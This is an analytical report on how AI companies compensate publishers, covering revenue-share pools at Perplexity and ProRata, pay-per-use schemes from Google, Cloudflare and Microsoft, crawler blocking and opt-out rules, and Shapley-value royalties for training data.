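The $42.5 million pool gives early partners better terms than the percentage alone would. Raising that much at $4 a month each would take about 885,000 subscribers for a year, more than three times as many as Perplexity had at the end of 2024. For early partners, Comet Plus therefore resembles a fixed sum that they divide according to use. Chan said publishers could make "millions", but neither she nor the participants gave Digiday a figure for actual payments.

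### How income can leave the royalty base

A company can reduce what it owes publishers without lowering the percentage, most simply by selling the licensed product as part of a bundle. If only separate sales of Comet Plus count, a customer who moves from the $5 plan to Pro pays Perplexity four times as much, but publishers get nothing from her.

New kinds of charges can have a similar effect. In September 2026, Perplexity began requiring usage credits for Comet's browser control, which lets the AI operate web pages, according to *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026). A contract that counted only subscription fees would miss spending on credits. Perplexity also plans to support its free version through partnerships with device makers, according to *Perplexity shuns ads for enterprises, devices* (The Deep View, 2026). If a phone company pays to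 install an AI search product, users may read answers drawn from newspapers without generating any subscription or advertising revenue to share.

Publishers bear part of the cost when a company like Perplexity changes how it charges, but they have no say in the change. Such changes don't require a plan to cheat publishers. Companies often change how they charge, and Perplexity said it dropped advertisements for the sake of users' trust.

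Each possible base has a different weakness:

- **Advertising** is easy to connect to particular sources, because an advertisement appears with one answer. It yields nothing from answers without advertisements.
- **Subscriptions** are steadier, but the fee covers a month of mixed use, some of which has nothing to do with publishers.
- **All revenue** is the hardest to avoid. It also includes income from work such as writing code, so a developer will agree only to a much lower percentage.

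A publisher could protect itself with a minimum payment per question or per user, which would restore some of the certainty of a fixed fee. It would also need the right to inspect the AI company's accounts, since its own records don't show what the company earned or how often answers cited its rivals.

At other companies, advertising is becoming a larger source of revenue that could be shared. OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT since January 2026 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience*), and Google sells them in both AI Overviews and AI Mode, SQ Magazine reports. Google pays some publishers for its AI answers through a "pay-per-value" scheme (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). About 100 publishers were in the scheme by September 2026, and some of the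 smaller ones received less than 0.1% of what they earned from advertising on their own sites (Rijo, 2026, *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*).

### ProRata's equal split

ProRata began with a broader promise to publishers that "content owners always receive a 50% share of revenues" when its search engine, Gist, uses their work (ProRata, 2025). Gist opened in December 2024 and answers only from licensed material. By June 2025, 500 publications had signed up, according to Digiday's *Boston Globe, Future, Vox Media join ProRata’s generative AI licensing model*.

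ProRata allocates revenue by what an answer contains instead of by counting links. Gross told Caltech's alumni association that a language model breaks the finished answer into separate claims, searches for each one in the original documents and calculates how much each source contributed. *Newstex-ProRata content licensing partnership for fair AI attribution* (Ellis, 2025) quotes a ProRata executive who says the company divides publishers' half in proportion to those contributions. Users see the contributions as a bar beside the answer.

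Suppose an answer contains ten claims of equal weight, five from a local newspaper, three from a magazine and two from a trade journal. If the answer earns 4 cents, the publishers share 2 cents: 1 cent for the newspaper, 0.6 for the magazine and 0.4 for the journal. Under Perplexity's 2024 formula, a source that supplied half of an answer earned no more than one that supplied a minor detail if each had one page cited.

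This comes closer to passing the third test, whether better content earns more. But finding a claim in a document doesn't establish who discovered it. If the newspaper spent six months uncovering a fraud and the magazine repeated the finding the next day, a search for matching text could credit either of them. Counting claims also doesn't pay a publisher more for a claim that was expensive to find. ProRata could give more weight to original work, but it would then have to judge which publisher's work was original.

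Another limit, which also applies to Perplexity's pool, is that publishers as a group may gain nothing when one of them improves its reporting, although each has an incentive to do so. Suppose a publisher in the middle row of the table improves its reporting and raises its share of use from 2% to 2.4%. It earns about $50,000 more, but all of that comes from other publishers unless the better reporting attracts new subscribers.

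ProRata's larger problem has been finding revenue to share. Media Operator's *Are AI Platforms’ Rev Shares a Good Move for Publishers?* said the scheme was unlikely to bring the average publisher much money, but praised the prominent links and said small payments from many AI products might add up. ProRata's total payments are not publicly known.

A ProRata executive told Press Gazette that Gist had been a "proof of concept" and that much of the work had moved to tools for publishers' own sites. In June 2026, five large publishers were adopting the company's updated search bar and advertising format, according to MediaPost's *5 Publishers Strengthen 'Q&A Economy' With Answer Engine, Ads* (2026). The tool suggests questions about the article on the page, answers them from the publisher's content, and lets advertisers sponsor a question, as Ads of Brands' *5 Major Publishers Adopting Gist's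 New Ad Format* explains.

This version has a better chance of making both sides richer, because readers are already on the publisher's site and the answers may keep them there. It also avoids most of the problem of dividing money among rivals. But it does nothing about readers who get their answers from Google or ChatGPT without visiting the site.

### Publishers that sue Perplexity instead

Many publishers have sued Perplexity rather than accept a percentage of revenue. A judge let News Corp's copyright case proceed in August 2025. The Japanese newspaper groups Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun sued the day after Perplexity announced Comet Plus. *The New York Times* sued in December, alleging that Perplexity had tried to access its site more than 175,000 times in one month and had disguised its crawlers to get past the paper's blocks. The courts have not yet decided these cases.

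Publishers can move between opposing Perplexity and partnering with it. Condé Nast sent Perplexity a legal demand to stop using its content before joining Comet Plus. CNN was a launch partner, according to PPC Land, but has since sued Perplexity for copying its work, as Tobitt reports. Taking part in a revenue share evidently doesn't settle every dispute over how a company obtains or uses content.

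The lawsuits may also have improved the offer. Jacob Salamon, an executive at Trusted Media Brands, told Digiday that Perplexity was probably trying to prevent disputes.

Publishers that believe Perplexity will use their articles anyway have little to lose by joining. Two executives made this point to Digiday about the 2024 programme, saying AI companies were already taking online content for free. Such a publisher can prefer a small payment to none without thinking the price fair. The second test, whether each side does better than its outside option, is easy to pass when a publisher's outside option is to have its articles used without payment.

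News Corp has better options than a share of Perplexity's revenue. OpenAI pays it about $50 million a year, more than Perplexity's entire initial pool for its early partners. News Corp could also win damages in court.

Early partners also benefit when others stay out. Suppose that partners supply only a tenth of the content used in Comet, and that one of them supplies 2% of the total. Because only partners are paid, this one supplies 20% of the content that earns a share, and it receives $2.5 million from the pot in the middle row. If every other publisher joined, it would receive $250,000 for the same articles.

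If News Corp or the *Times* wins, Perplexity will have to license their work or do without it. Adding them to the pool would reduce payments to existing partners unless their articles attracted enough new subscribers to make up the difference.

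## Payment by measured use at Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft

When a new publisher joins a revenue pool like Perplexity's, the existing partners can earn less from the same articles. A fixed price per use avoids this, because what an AI company owes one publisher doesn't depend on how many others it pays. But someone has to define a use and measure how often each publisher's content is used.

Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft are each trying a version of payment by measured use. Google pays some websites when it judges that their pages contributed to an AI answer. Cloudflare, whose network sits between more than 20% of the web and its visitors, bills AI companies on behalf of site owners. Microsoft runs a marketplace where AI companies can license content. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare And Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compares the three programs by how they pay, how much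 control owners keep and what they report.

### What counts as a use

Cloudflare's first scheme, Pay Per Crawl, began as a private trial in July 2025 and charged for each page a crawler fetched. When a crawler requested a page, Cloudflare replied with "402 Payment Required", a web standard that had rarely been used, as PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations* explains. If the crawler agreed to pay, Cloudflare delivered the page and handled the billing. Site owners could let each crawler in for free, charge it or block it. But they could set only one price for the whole site, so an AI company paid the same for a six-month investigation as for a page of football scores.

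Crawls are easy to count, but they are a poor guide to a page's value. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, a Cloudflare post from July 2026, points out that a company might crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it. Prices start at $0.001 a page in a guide from Prebid, an advertising-technology group, according to Rijo. At that price, two invented pages would earn:

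| | Crawls | Answers using it | Paid per crawl | Paid per use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Report of a court ruling | 1 | 1,000 | $0.001 | $1.00 |
| Old events listing | 1,000 | 0 | $1.00 | $0 |

Cloudflare's data suggest that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots is of pages that haven't changed since the last visit. This wastes computing power on both sides, so both would gain if crawlers knew which pages to skip. Cloudflare is testing signals that would tell them, and its chief executive says OpenAI already pays for such hints (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*).

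However, if sites charged per crawl, a typical site would lose about half its income once crawlers stopped making wasted visits, even though the AI company would have the same content as before. The site would earn more by hiding that a page was unchanged, or by continuing to make trivial edits.

The unit of payment also determines whether a payment can make up for lost visits. Suppose AI answers reduce visits to publishers by one for every four questions, roughly as in the AI Overviews experiment. At the advertising rates used earlier for Wikipedia, publishers lose between 0.23 and 0.78 cents per answer. A fee of 0.1 cents for each page used would cover the lower loss if the answer drew on three paid pages, and the higher loss if it drew on eight. The same fee per crawl would cover almost none of the loss if the AI company kept a copy of each page and reused it.

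Companies define "use" differently. Ceramic.ai, an AI search company working with Cloudflare, pays when a publisher's content appears in its search results. Conroy expects AI agents to run dozens of searches to answer one question. If a page appeared in ten of them, its publisher could earn ten payments even if the final answer left the page out. You.com, another AI search company, lets agents buy a single premium article when they need it, so the publisher earns money whether or not the article helps.

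### Google's "AI contribution" pilot

Google sets a stricter test, paying only when it judges that a page contributed "significantly" to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, Davies and Guaglione reported in September 2026. Outsiders had noticed the name "AI contribution" in Google's support pages by April, when Search Engine Roundtable guessed in *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026) that it was a report on citations.

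Site owners who join see a monthly sum in Search Console, the Google dashboard that shows how their pages perform. They also see some past payments, but no explanation of how Google calculated them.

The missing details could determine which sources Google pays. Suppose Google required a source to supply at least a fifth of an answer before paying it. Google would pay a local newspaper that supplied half of an answer, but would pay nothing to ten newspapers that each supplied a tenth. Google has not said whether it uses a threshold like this.

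The secrecy also makes it hard for the scheme to pass the third test, which is whether better content earns more. A publisher whose payment drops from $1,000 to $500 can't tell whether people asked fewer questions, a rival wrote a better article or Google changed its formula. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced that owners can now see how often their site appears in AI features, which gives them a partial check. If appearances held steady while the payment halved, the publisher would know it was earning less per appearance. It still wouldn't know which articles had earned the money, so it couldn't commission more like them.

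One person described the pilot to Davies and Guaglione as "quite black box". Critics also called it a legal fig leaf, meaning that small payments might help Google defend itself against complaints that it takes content for nothing. Google replied that the scheme is an early test of ways to pay for good content, and that it already gives websites visitors and tools. In June, Google vice-president Erickson had described the pilot in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* as a trial with websites that help to keep AI answers fresh and factual.

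The small sums that some sites have received are consistent with either account. So is the timing, since the first sightings came after the European Commission had opened an investigation into Google's AI features. Google's next steps should be better evidence, because if it wants to reward good work, it will eventually have to tell publishers what it is rewarding.

Google already paid publishers in other ways. Erickson says the company pays more than 5,500 European publications to show extracts in Search, including in its AI features, and more than 2,800 partners in its News Showcase programme. The new pilot bases payment on what the content contributes to an answer and is open to many kinds of content besides news.

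Davies and Guaglione found that it appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones. That may be because large publishers are holding out for fixed fees like those OpenAI pays, which Google has mostly avoided.

### Cloudflare's switch from crawls to uses

Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a public test of its newer scheme on 30 September 2026. AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare sends the bills and pays the publishers.

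Uses are a better unit than crawls but harder to verify. Cloudflare can count crawls because every request passes through its network, but nothing passes through it when an AI company answers a question from a stored copy. The scheme therefore pays for the uses that buyers report (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). If a company used a page 1,000 times and reported 600, the publisher would lose 40% of the income it was due for that page, and its crawl records would look normal. Asking the AI product many questions and noting which sources it cited would catch only large omissions. A proper audit would need the AI company's own records.

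Cloudflare has some power to punish dishonesty. It gives well-behaved bots a "Verified" status and withdraws it from those that ignore site owners' stated limits on reuse. Losing the status can shut a bot out of sites across Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare could presumably also withdraw it from the bots of a company that under-reported, if it found out.

Publishers in the Ceramic trial learn more than those in Google's pilot. They can see which searches led to their content, which page and extract appeared, and how high it ranked on average. An editor who sees many searches about school closures can send a reporter to the next school board meeting, so the third test is easier to pass in this trial. Whether the extra reporting pays for itself depends on the price.

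Publishers have less say over that price than they had under Pay Per Crawl, where the site owner set it. Under Pay Per Use, AI companies bring their own payment models and publishers decide whether to opt in. Conroy calls the arrangement an experiment, and Ceramic and You.com are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so the early payments will be weak evidence of what the largest developers would pay.

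Cloudflare hasn't abandoned charging for access. Its Monetization Gateway, which Southern describes as a closed trial, charges AI agents for each request.

### Microsoft's marketplace

Microsoft introduced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026, after designing it with AP, Condé Nast, People Inc. and other American publishers. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) explains that publishers set the licence terms and AI companies choose content for particular kinds of grounding. Microsoft then reports how the AI companies used the content. Microsoft was the first buyer, for its assistant Copilot, and Yahoo was joining.

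The payment is supposed to follow "delivered value". Microsoft vice-president Nikhil Kolar admitted in Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace* that the company was still working out how to measure that. He contrasted a user who only wants a match score with one whose important decision depends on a particular source. Dozens of sites can supply the score, so an AI company would pay little for any one of them and far more for a source it couldn't replace.

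Prices tied this closely to value would vary from one question to the next, and Kolar also wants buyers to know roughly what they will owe. A flat rate would make the bill predictable, but buyers would pay as much for the score as for the specialist advice.

The marketplace may well pass the first test, whether cooperation raises the total. Much of its content is behind paywalls or in specialised archives, so AI products may not be able to use it otherwise. Microsoft says this content improved answers in its own trials. Kolar mentioned a "marked improvement" in how often users got what they wanted but gave no figures, so it isn't clear how much extra revenue there is to share.

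Microsoft negotiated each pilot contract separately. It hopes to replace these with a standard contract that a publisher can accept with a click. It did the same for MSN, its news site, which now carries 18,000 brands. A standard contract would help small publishers that can't spend months negotiating. Publishers with existing licences could use the marketplace just to deliver their content.

Tim Frank, another Microsoft vice-president, said the company would charge a low technology fee and take no cut of transactions, according to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026). He denied any conflict of interest, but Microsoft is also a buyer and benefits from low prices for the content Copilot uses. If it took a percentage of transactions, it would at least gain something when prices rose. The concern would ease if more buyers competed for the content,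 and Frank said Microsoft was talking to other AI companies.

### Who counts, who sets the price and who can leave

The schemes give publishers different kinds of power:

| | Google's pilot | Pay Per Crawl | Pay Per Use | Microsoft's marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What earns money | A significant contribution | A crawl | A reported use | "Delivered value" |
| Who counts | Google | Cloudflare | The AI company | Microsoft, at least for Copilot |
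| What the publisher can check | A monthly sum and a separate count of appearances | Crawls of its site | Reports passed on by Cloudflare | Usage reports |
| Who sets the price | Google | The publisher | The AI company proposes, the publisher accepts or declines | Negotiated in the pilot, with a standard contract planned |

Publishers can leave any of these payment schemes, but doing so does not necessarily remove their content from the AI product. Google includes websites in its AI search features unless they opt out, so a publisher that quits the pilot without opting out loses the money while Google continues to use its pages.

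### Blocking crawlers by default

Websites usually refuse crawlers by listing them in a file called robots.txt. A crawler can ignore this file, but Cloudflare can enforce the refusal by blocking the crawler.

From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default settings for new websites block two kinds of bot from pages with advertisements: crawlers that gather training data and agents that fetch pages for a user. Writing for Cloudflare in *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows that the owner wanted a person to see the page. Search crawlers can still enter because they are the most likely to send visitors. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) reported that the defaults would also cover free customers who had never changed their settings. All owners can override the defaults.

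If thousands of sites leave the default in place, publishers could refuse together without having to organise. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, one creator's refusal barely weakens the AI, but if all creators refused, they would regain their old earnings. The effect will build slowly if the default covers mainly new sites, and it doesn't affect copies that developers already hold.

Some crawlers gather pages for both search and AI training. The most important is Googlebot, Google's main crawler, and Apple and Microsoft have similar ones. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* states that any setting that blocks training will now block these crawlers too. A site owner who doesn't notice the change could block Google from the pages that earn advertising money. Customers could opt out of the change before the deadline.

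Cloudflare wants Google and others to split their crawlers by purpose, so that a site can accept one use and refuse another. A single publisher can't force Google to do this by blocking its crawler, because the publisher would lose its search visitors while Google would lose only one site. A large part of the web might be able to force the change by blocking the crawler at the same time. The Next Web doubts that one company can bring this about, partly because Google and Apple already offer opt-outs that may get their crawlers past the block.

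### What happened to publishers that blocked AI

Most large news publishers had used robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers long before these defaults. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied how this affected their audience. Its main sample was 30 large news sites, including CNN, *The New York Times* and the BBC. Archived robots.txt files showed that 24 of them eventually blocked at least one AI crawler, mostly from mid-2023 onwards.

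Because the sites blocked at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare each one with sites that hadn't blocked yet or never did. They looked at weekly visits from 12 weeks before the block to 6 weeks after it and repeated the analysis with three sources of traffic data. Converted from logarithms to percentages, their estimates are:

| Traffic data | Change in visits after blocking | Confidence interval |
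|---|---:|---:|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

SimilarWeb and Semrush estimate total visits to a site. Comscore records the browsing of a panel of American households, so a fall in its figures can't be the result of publishers blocking bots. Comscore is therefore the most relevant source, but also the least precise. When Zhao and Berman applied a different statistical method to the Comscore data, the estimated loss shrank to about 2% and could easily have been zero.

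Their other checks support the main result. Before the blocking, traffic at the sites that blocked had moved in step with traffic at the others, and falling traffic didn't predict which sites would block. Of the 24 sites, 19 changed nothing else in their robots.txt files around the same time, and none of the other five changed its rules for search engines. They found no comparable drop when they assigned random blocking dates to the sites.

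The explanation is less certain. Few readers arrived through chatbot links at the time, so lost referrals can't be the main cause. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocking publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. But a block doesn't remove articles from a model already trained on them, and in 2023 chatbots fetched live pages much less than they do now. A 7% loss within six weeks also seems fast for an effect that depends on people gradually forgetting a brand.

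The loss may also have been temporary. The estimates stay negative over a longer period but are no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, the Semrush data show a 3.4% fall for those ranked 51 to 100 and a 1.7% rise for those ranked 101 to 500, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Traffic data for small sites are poor, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect there.

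If a publisher with 100 million visits a month did lose 7% of them, it would lose between $63,000 and $217,000 a month at the same advertising rates as before. To earn this back at $0.001 a crawl, it would need at least 63 million paid crawls a month. But a licence worth $5 million a year, a tenth of what OpenAI pays News Corp, would bring in about $417,000 a month. For a large publisher with a real chance of a licence, blocking could be a cheap way to get one. Zhao and Berman mention this possibility and also saw some publishers lift their blocks in 2024.

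The main analysis ends just before AI Overviews arrived. A publisher that refuses AI crawlers today gives up a place in products that many more people use, so it could lose more than publishers did in the period studied. But developers also rely more on fresh pages now, so a refusal puts more pressure on them.

### Opting out of Google's AI features

A publisher can block ChatGPT's crawler without affecting its Google listing. Refusing Google's AI was harder, because for a long time the available controls also affected ordinary search results. In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, issued an order intended to let publishers refuse AI use without affecting their search results.

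The order covers grounding inside and outside Google Search, as well as training, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on selected material). The CMA added fine-tuning after many respondents warned that Google might otherwise use it to get round a refusal of grounding. Publishers must be able to withhold a whole section of a site or a single page. Some also wanted separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA saw no convincing case for more detailed controls. It also considered making Google split its crawler before settling on controls.

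The same order requires Google to credit publishers clearly and give them detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Those figures could help a publisher judge whether an offer from Google is fair.

On the day of the order, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a trial of a new switch in Search Console, which Google first offered to a limited group of owners. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, a site that opts out no longer appears in AI search features, even as a link, and Google can't use its pages to ground the answers there. Google says it doesn't use this choice to rank ordinary results. The switch doesn't affect training, for which owners need a separate control called Google-Extended. The main British deadline passed in early December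 2026, and single-page controls are due by March 2027.

Opting out won't necessarily bring visitors back. Google warns that AI features will still show content from other sites, which "may appear similar to yours". Hiding Overviews brought clicks back in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but the experiment removed the whole summary. If one publisher withdraws and Google writes the same summary from rival publishers' pages, the publisher that withdrew probably regains few clicks on its ordinary search result and loses any clicks from being cited. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* says the publisher also loses data on how people use AI features to reach its site.

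The right to refuse is most valuable to a publisher with content nobody else has. If the only reporter at a court hearing withholds her story, Google can't summarise it and readers have to visit her paper. Page-level controls would let the paper withhold that story but still be cited in AI answers for its football scores, which readers can find elsewhere anyway.

The British rules don't require Google to pay anyone, but the CMA has said it will bring forward further measures on a "fair exchange of value" if needed.

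The European Union has moved more slowly on opt-outs. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI on unfair terms. The Commission is concerned that publishers can't refuse "without losing access to Google Search", as quoted in Davies and Cohen's submission to the CMA. The investigation also covers videos that people upload to YouTube, according to PYMNTS.

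In July 2026 the Commission fined Google under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat other businesses. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million* (2026) says talks will continue on how Google should apply the principles of that decision to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Later in the year, Reuters saw an EU questionnaire about letting publishers opt out of Google's AI features while keeping their place in ordinary search. PYMNTS reported that the answers could influence the investigation. The Commission may therefore still ask Google for controls similar to Britain's.

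## Shapley royalties: dividing revenue by contribution to training

When an AI product fetches a page to answer a question, someone can count the fetch and pay for it. Contributions to training are harder to measure, because a model learns from millions of documents and there is no record of which ones helped produce a given paragraph or picture. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model with and without each owner's work to measure how much the output depends on it.

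The Shapley royalty proposal is an alternative to restricting AI models. Developers can leave copyrighted work out of training or stop a model from producing anything too similar to it, but either approach can make the model worse, and litigation wastes both sides' money. Under the proposal, owners permit training and receive part of the revenue from each output. The developer gets better data, and the owners have a reason to keep supplying it.

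### From an output to a payment

Suppose a developer has a base model trained only on public-domain material, and two owners, A and B, offer their work. The developer trains three more models, one with A's work added, one with B's and one with both. It releases the last of these, and a user pays for a sentence that the model writes. The developer then calculates how likely each of the four models was to write that same sentence:

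| Work added | Chance of the same sentence | Value in bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 in 1,024 | 0 |
| A's | 1 in 256 | 2 |
| B's | 1 in 512 | 1 |
| Both | 1 in 64 | 4 |

Each doubling of the chance counts as one bit. For any group of owners S, the value of their work is

v(S) = log₂ [ p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ]

where x is the output, p_S(x) is the probability that a model trained with the group's work produces it, and p_∅(x) is the same probability for the base model.

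Data owners A and B add 4 bits together but only 2 and 1 separately, so there is an extra bit to divide between them. The Shapley value credits each owner with their average contribution over the orders in which they could have joined. If A joins first, A adds 2 and B then adds 2. If B joins first, B adds 1 and A then adds 3. On average, A adds 2.5 and B adds 1.5.

With n owners, the Shapley value of owner i is

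φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include owner i, and |S| is the number of owners in the group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the owners in S join before i. The second is what i adds to that group.

Dividing each owner's value by the total gives A a royalty share of 62.5% and B a share of 37.5%. If an owner's work makes the output less likely, that owner's value is negative, and Wang and colleagues replace it with zero. The developer pays the owners a fraction β of its revenue. If the user paid $1 and β is 0.5, A receives 31.25 cents, B receives 18.75 cents and the developer keeps the rest.

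The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the owners' values add up to the value of all their work together.
- Symmetry: two owners who add the same amount to every group have the same value.
- Dummy player: an owner who adds the same fixed amount to every group has exactly that value, so one who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if two sets of group values are added together, each owner's Shapley values add up too.

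However, the axioms apply to bits rather than to the money that owners want. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much revenue a model trained on each group's work would have earned, so they use the probabilities as a proxy. They also concede that efficiency loses its meaning once the values become percentages. The choice of scale also affects the result. If the developer counted the rise in probability instead of the rise in its logarithm, A's share would be about 57% instead of 62.5%. Neither scale measures how much the sentence was worth to the user.

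### Removing one owner at a time

A simpler method, called leave-one-out, compares the full model with one trained on everything except a single owner's work. Owner i's score is

v(N) − v(N without i)

where N is the group of all owners. In the example, A scores 3 and B scores 2, which adds up to more than the 4 bits they contributed.

Measuring a contribution by removing it works worst when work overlaps. Suppose two news agencies file the same report, and either copy is enough to add 4 bits. Removing one agency changes nothing, because the model can still learn the facts from the other, so neither gets paid. But removing both would lose all 4 bits. The Shapley value instead averages what each agency adds over both orders of joining. Whichever joins first adds 4 bits and the other adds none, so each averages 2 and gets half of the royalties.

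Training collections contain a lot of duplicated material, and leave-one-out scores give a work little credit when a copy of it remains in the collection. Wang and colleagues warn that even without exact copies, these scores can shrink towards zero when there are many sources. A developer negotiating with one publisher at a time has reason to value that publisher's work in much the same way, by how much the model would lose without it.

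### How much the developer keeps

Wang and colleagues expect the developer to choose β, but they suggest a way to calculate it. They add the developer to the game as a player without whom no group can produce anything. In the example, A, B and the developer can join in six orders. Their average contributions across these orders are 1.83 bits for the developer, 1.33 for A and 0.83 for B, so the two owners together receive 54%.

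The percentage depends on how much the owners' work overlaps. Suppose any one of n owners could supply everything the model needs. The developer is credited with the product's full value whenever at least one owner has joined before it. It receives no credit only if it joins first, which happens in one of every n + 1 orders, so the owners together receive 1/(n + 1) of the total.

If every owner is essential, the product is worth nothing until the last player joins. All n + 1 players are equally likely to be last, so the owners together receive n/(n + 1) of the revenue. In an intermediate case, each owner's work adds a fixed amount whatever the other owners supply. Credit for that work goes to the owner or the developer, whichever joins later, so the owners together receive half.

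| Number of owners | Any one is enough | Contributions simply add up | All are essential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 50% | 95% |

Twenty newspapers with the same story would therefore get about 0.24% each. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the developer received a much larger share than any single owner, both for a painting in Van Gogh's style and for a Sprite-style logo.

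Other choices in the set-up matter as much as the overlap. The values above are measured from the base model, so the developer gets no credit for what that model can already do. Crediting the developer with 6 bits for the base model would reduce the owners' share in the two-owner example from 54% to 22%. The calculation also assumes a single developer. If two equally good developers could use one indispensable archive, its owner would receive two-thirds instead of half. Developers and owners who disagreed about the percentage would probably end up arguing about the set-up.

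### Painters, logos and medical abstracts

The experiments with images used four owners at a time. Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on a collection of about 80,000 artworks, leaving out works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They then fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four painters' works and calculated each painter's share in new pictures, averaging over 20 pictures at a time. They did the same with logo images from Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google.

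The largest share went to the painter or brand that the picture imitated. When a prompt asked for a blend of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the method credited the painters whose styles went into it.

For text, they used a language model with 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tiny by current standards. They treated five collections as the "owners": medical abstracts, full medical papers, Wikipedia, computer code from GitHub and proceedings of the European Parliament. For a passage about how the spine moves during walking, the abstracts had the highest value and the full papers also scored well. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and the parliamentary proceedings, much of them not in English, had a negative one. For text from a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming posts, the GitHub code had the highest value.

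These results are encouraging for easy cases. A simpler measure of similarity might have given the largest shares to the same owners, and the tests don't show that the percentages match what a buyer would pay. Real disputes will often involve dozens of owners with similar work, where the right answer is less obvious.

The method gave different results when no owner's data had contributed especially to an output. Wang and colleagues asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which were not in any of the four brands' images, and the brands' shares were almost equal. They consider this reasonable because no brand gets a disproportionate amount. But a fixed β still gives the four brands the full royalty for a logo that none of them helped much to make. For a set of mathematics problems, every text collection except Wikipedia had a very low or negative value. With negative values set to zero, Wikipedia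 would receive most or all of the royalties, however little it had contributed.

### Retraining costs and noise

The number of possible groups of owners doubles with each new owner, and each group needs its own model. Four owners require 16 models, counting the base model, and 20 require 1,048,576. A developer can reuse these models to score any number of outputs, but it needs a new set for each new product it trains.

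Sampling reduces the computation required. A developer can try a random selection of joining orders instead of all of them, and score a small fraction of each day's outputs instead of millions. Scoring only a fraction of outputs gives the right average as long as an output's price is unrelated to who contributed to it, which is true if every request costs the same. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI*, a similar proposal from 2024, cautions that even sampling can require a great deal of computing.

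Estimating Shapley values takes much less computation for pages fetched to answer a question than for training data, since a company can rerun the answer without a page instead of retraining the model. The start-up Parallel already pays sources by estimated Shapley value when AI agents use their work, according to *Compensation Design* (2026).

Wang and colleagues think their scheme suits a handful of large owners. Training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data differ slightly, and this noise can be much larger than a small owner's contribution. Suppose a local newspaper's archive adds 0.001 bits to a typical output, while repeated measurements of its contribution vary by 0.1 bits. Estimating the contribution to within half its size would take about 40,000 measurements.

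Turning negative values into zero biases payments in favor of owners whose work makes no difference. Chance will sometimes make their work appear helpful, and they will be paid for it, but they lose nothing when it appears harmful. If there were thousands of such owners, together they could collect a noticeable part of the money.

### Copying and splitting

Suppose two publishers each have two articles about the same football match, and any one of the four is enough to train the model on it. Each publisher gets half the royalties. If the first publisher splits its articles between two companies, there are three owners with equal claims, and its two companies together collect two-thirds.

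Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that splitting raises an owner's expected total under a condition that often holds when additional data of the same kind bring diminishing gains. They also tested it on the four logo brands from the original experiments, each with 30 images, by dividing Google's and Sprite's sets into groups of 20 and 10. The combined shares of those two brands rose substantially. Even for a Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite each received a larger share than Vodafone.

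Their remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for each article or image and then add up the values of all the items an owner has. In the football example, each of the four articles gets a quarter, so each publisher gets half regardless of how many companies it sets up. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies both suitable versions of Shapley's four axioms and a fifth axiom, which requires that an owner's value not depend on how others group their data. They also found a faster way to approximate an owner's total. For a group that makes up a fixed fraction of the data, though, the number of models to train still grows slightly faster than the number of items, which rules out a direct calculation for a model trained on millions of documents.

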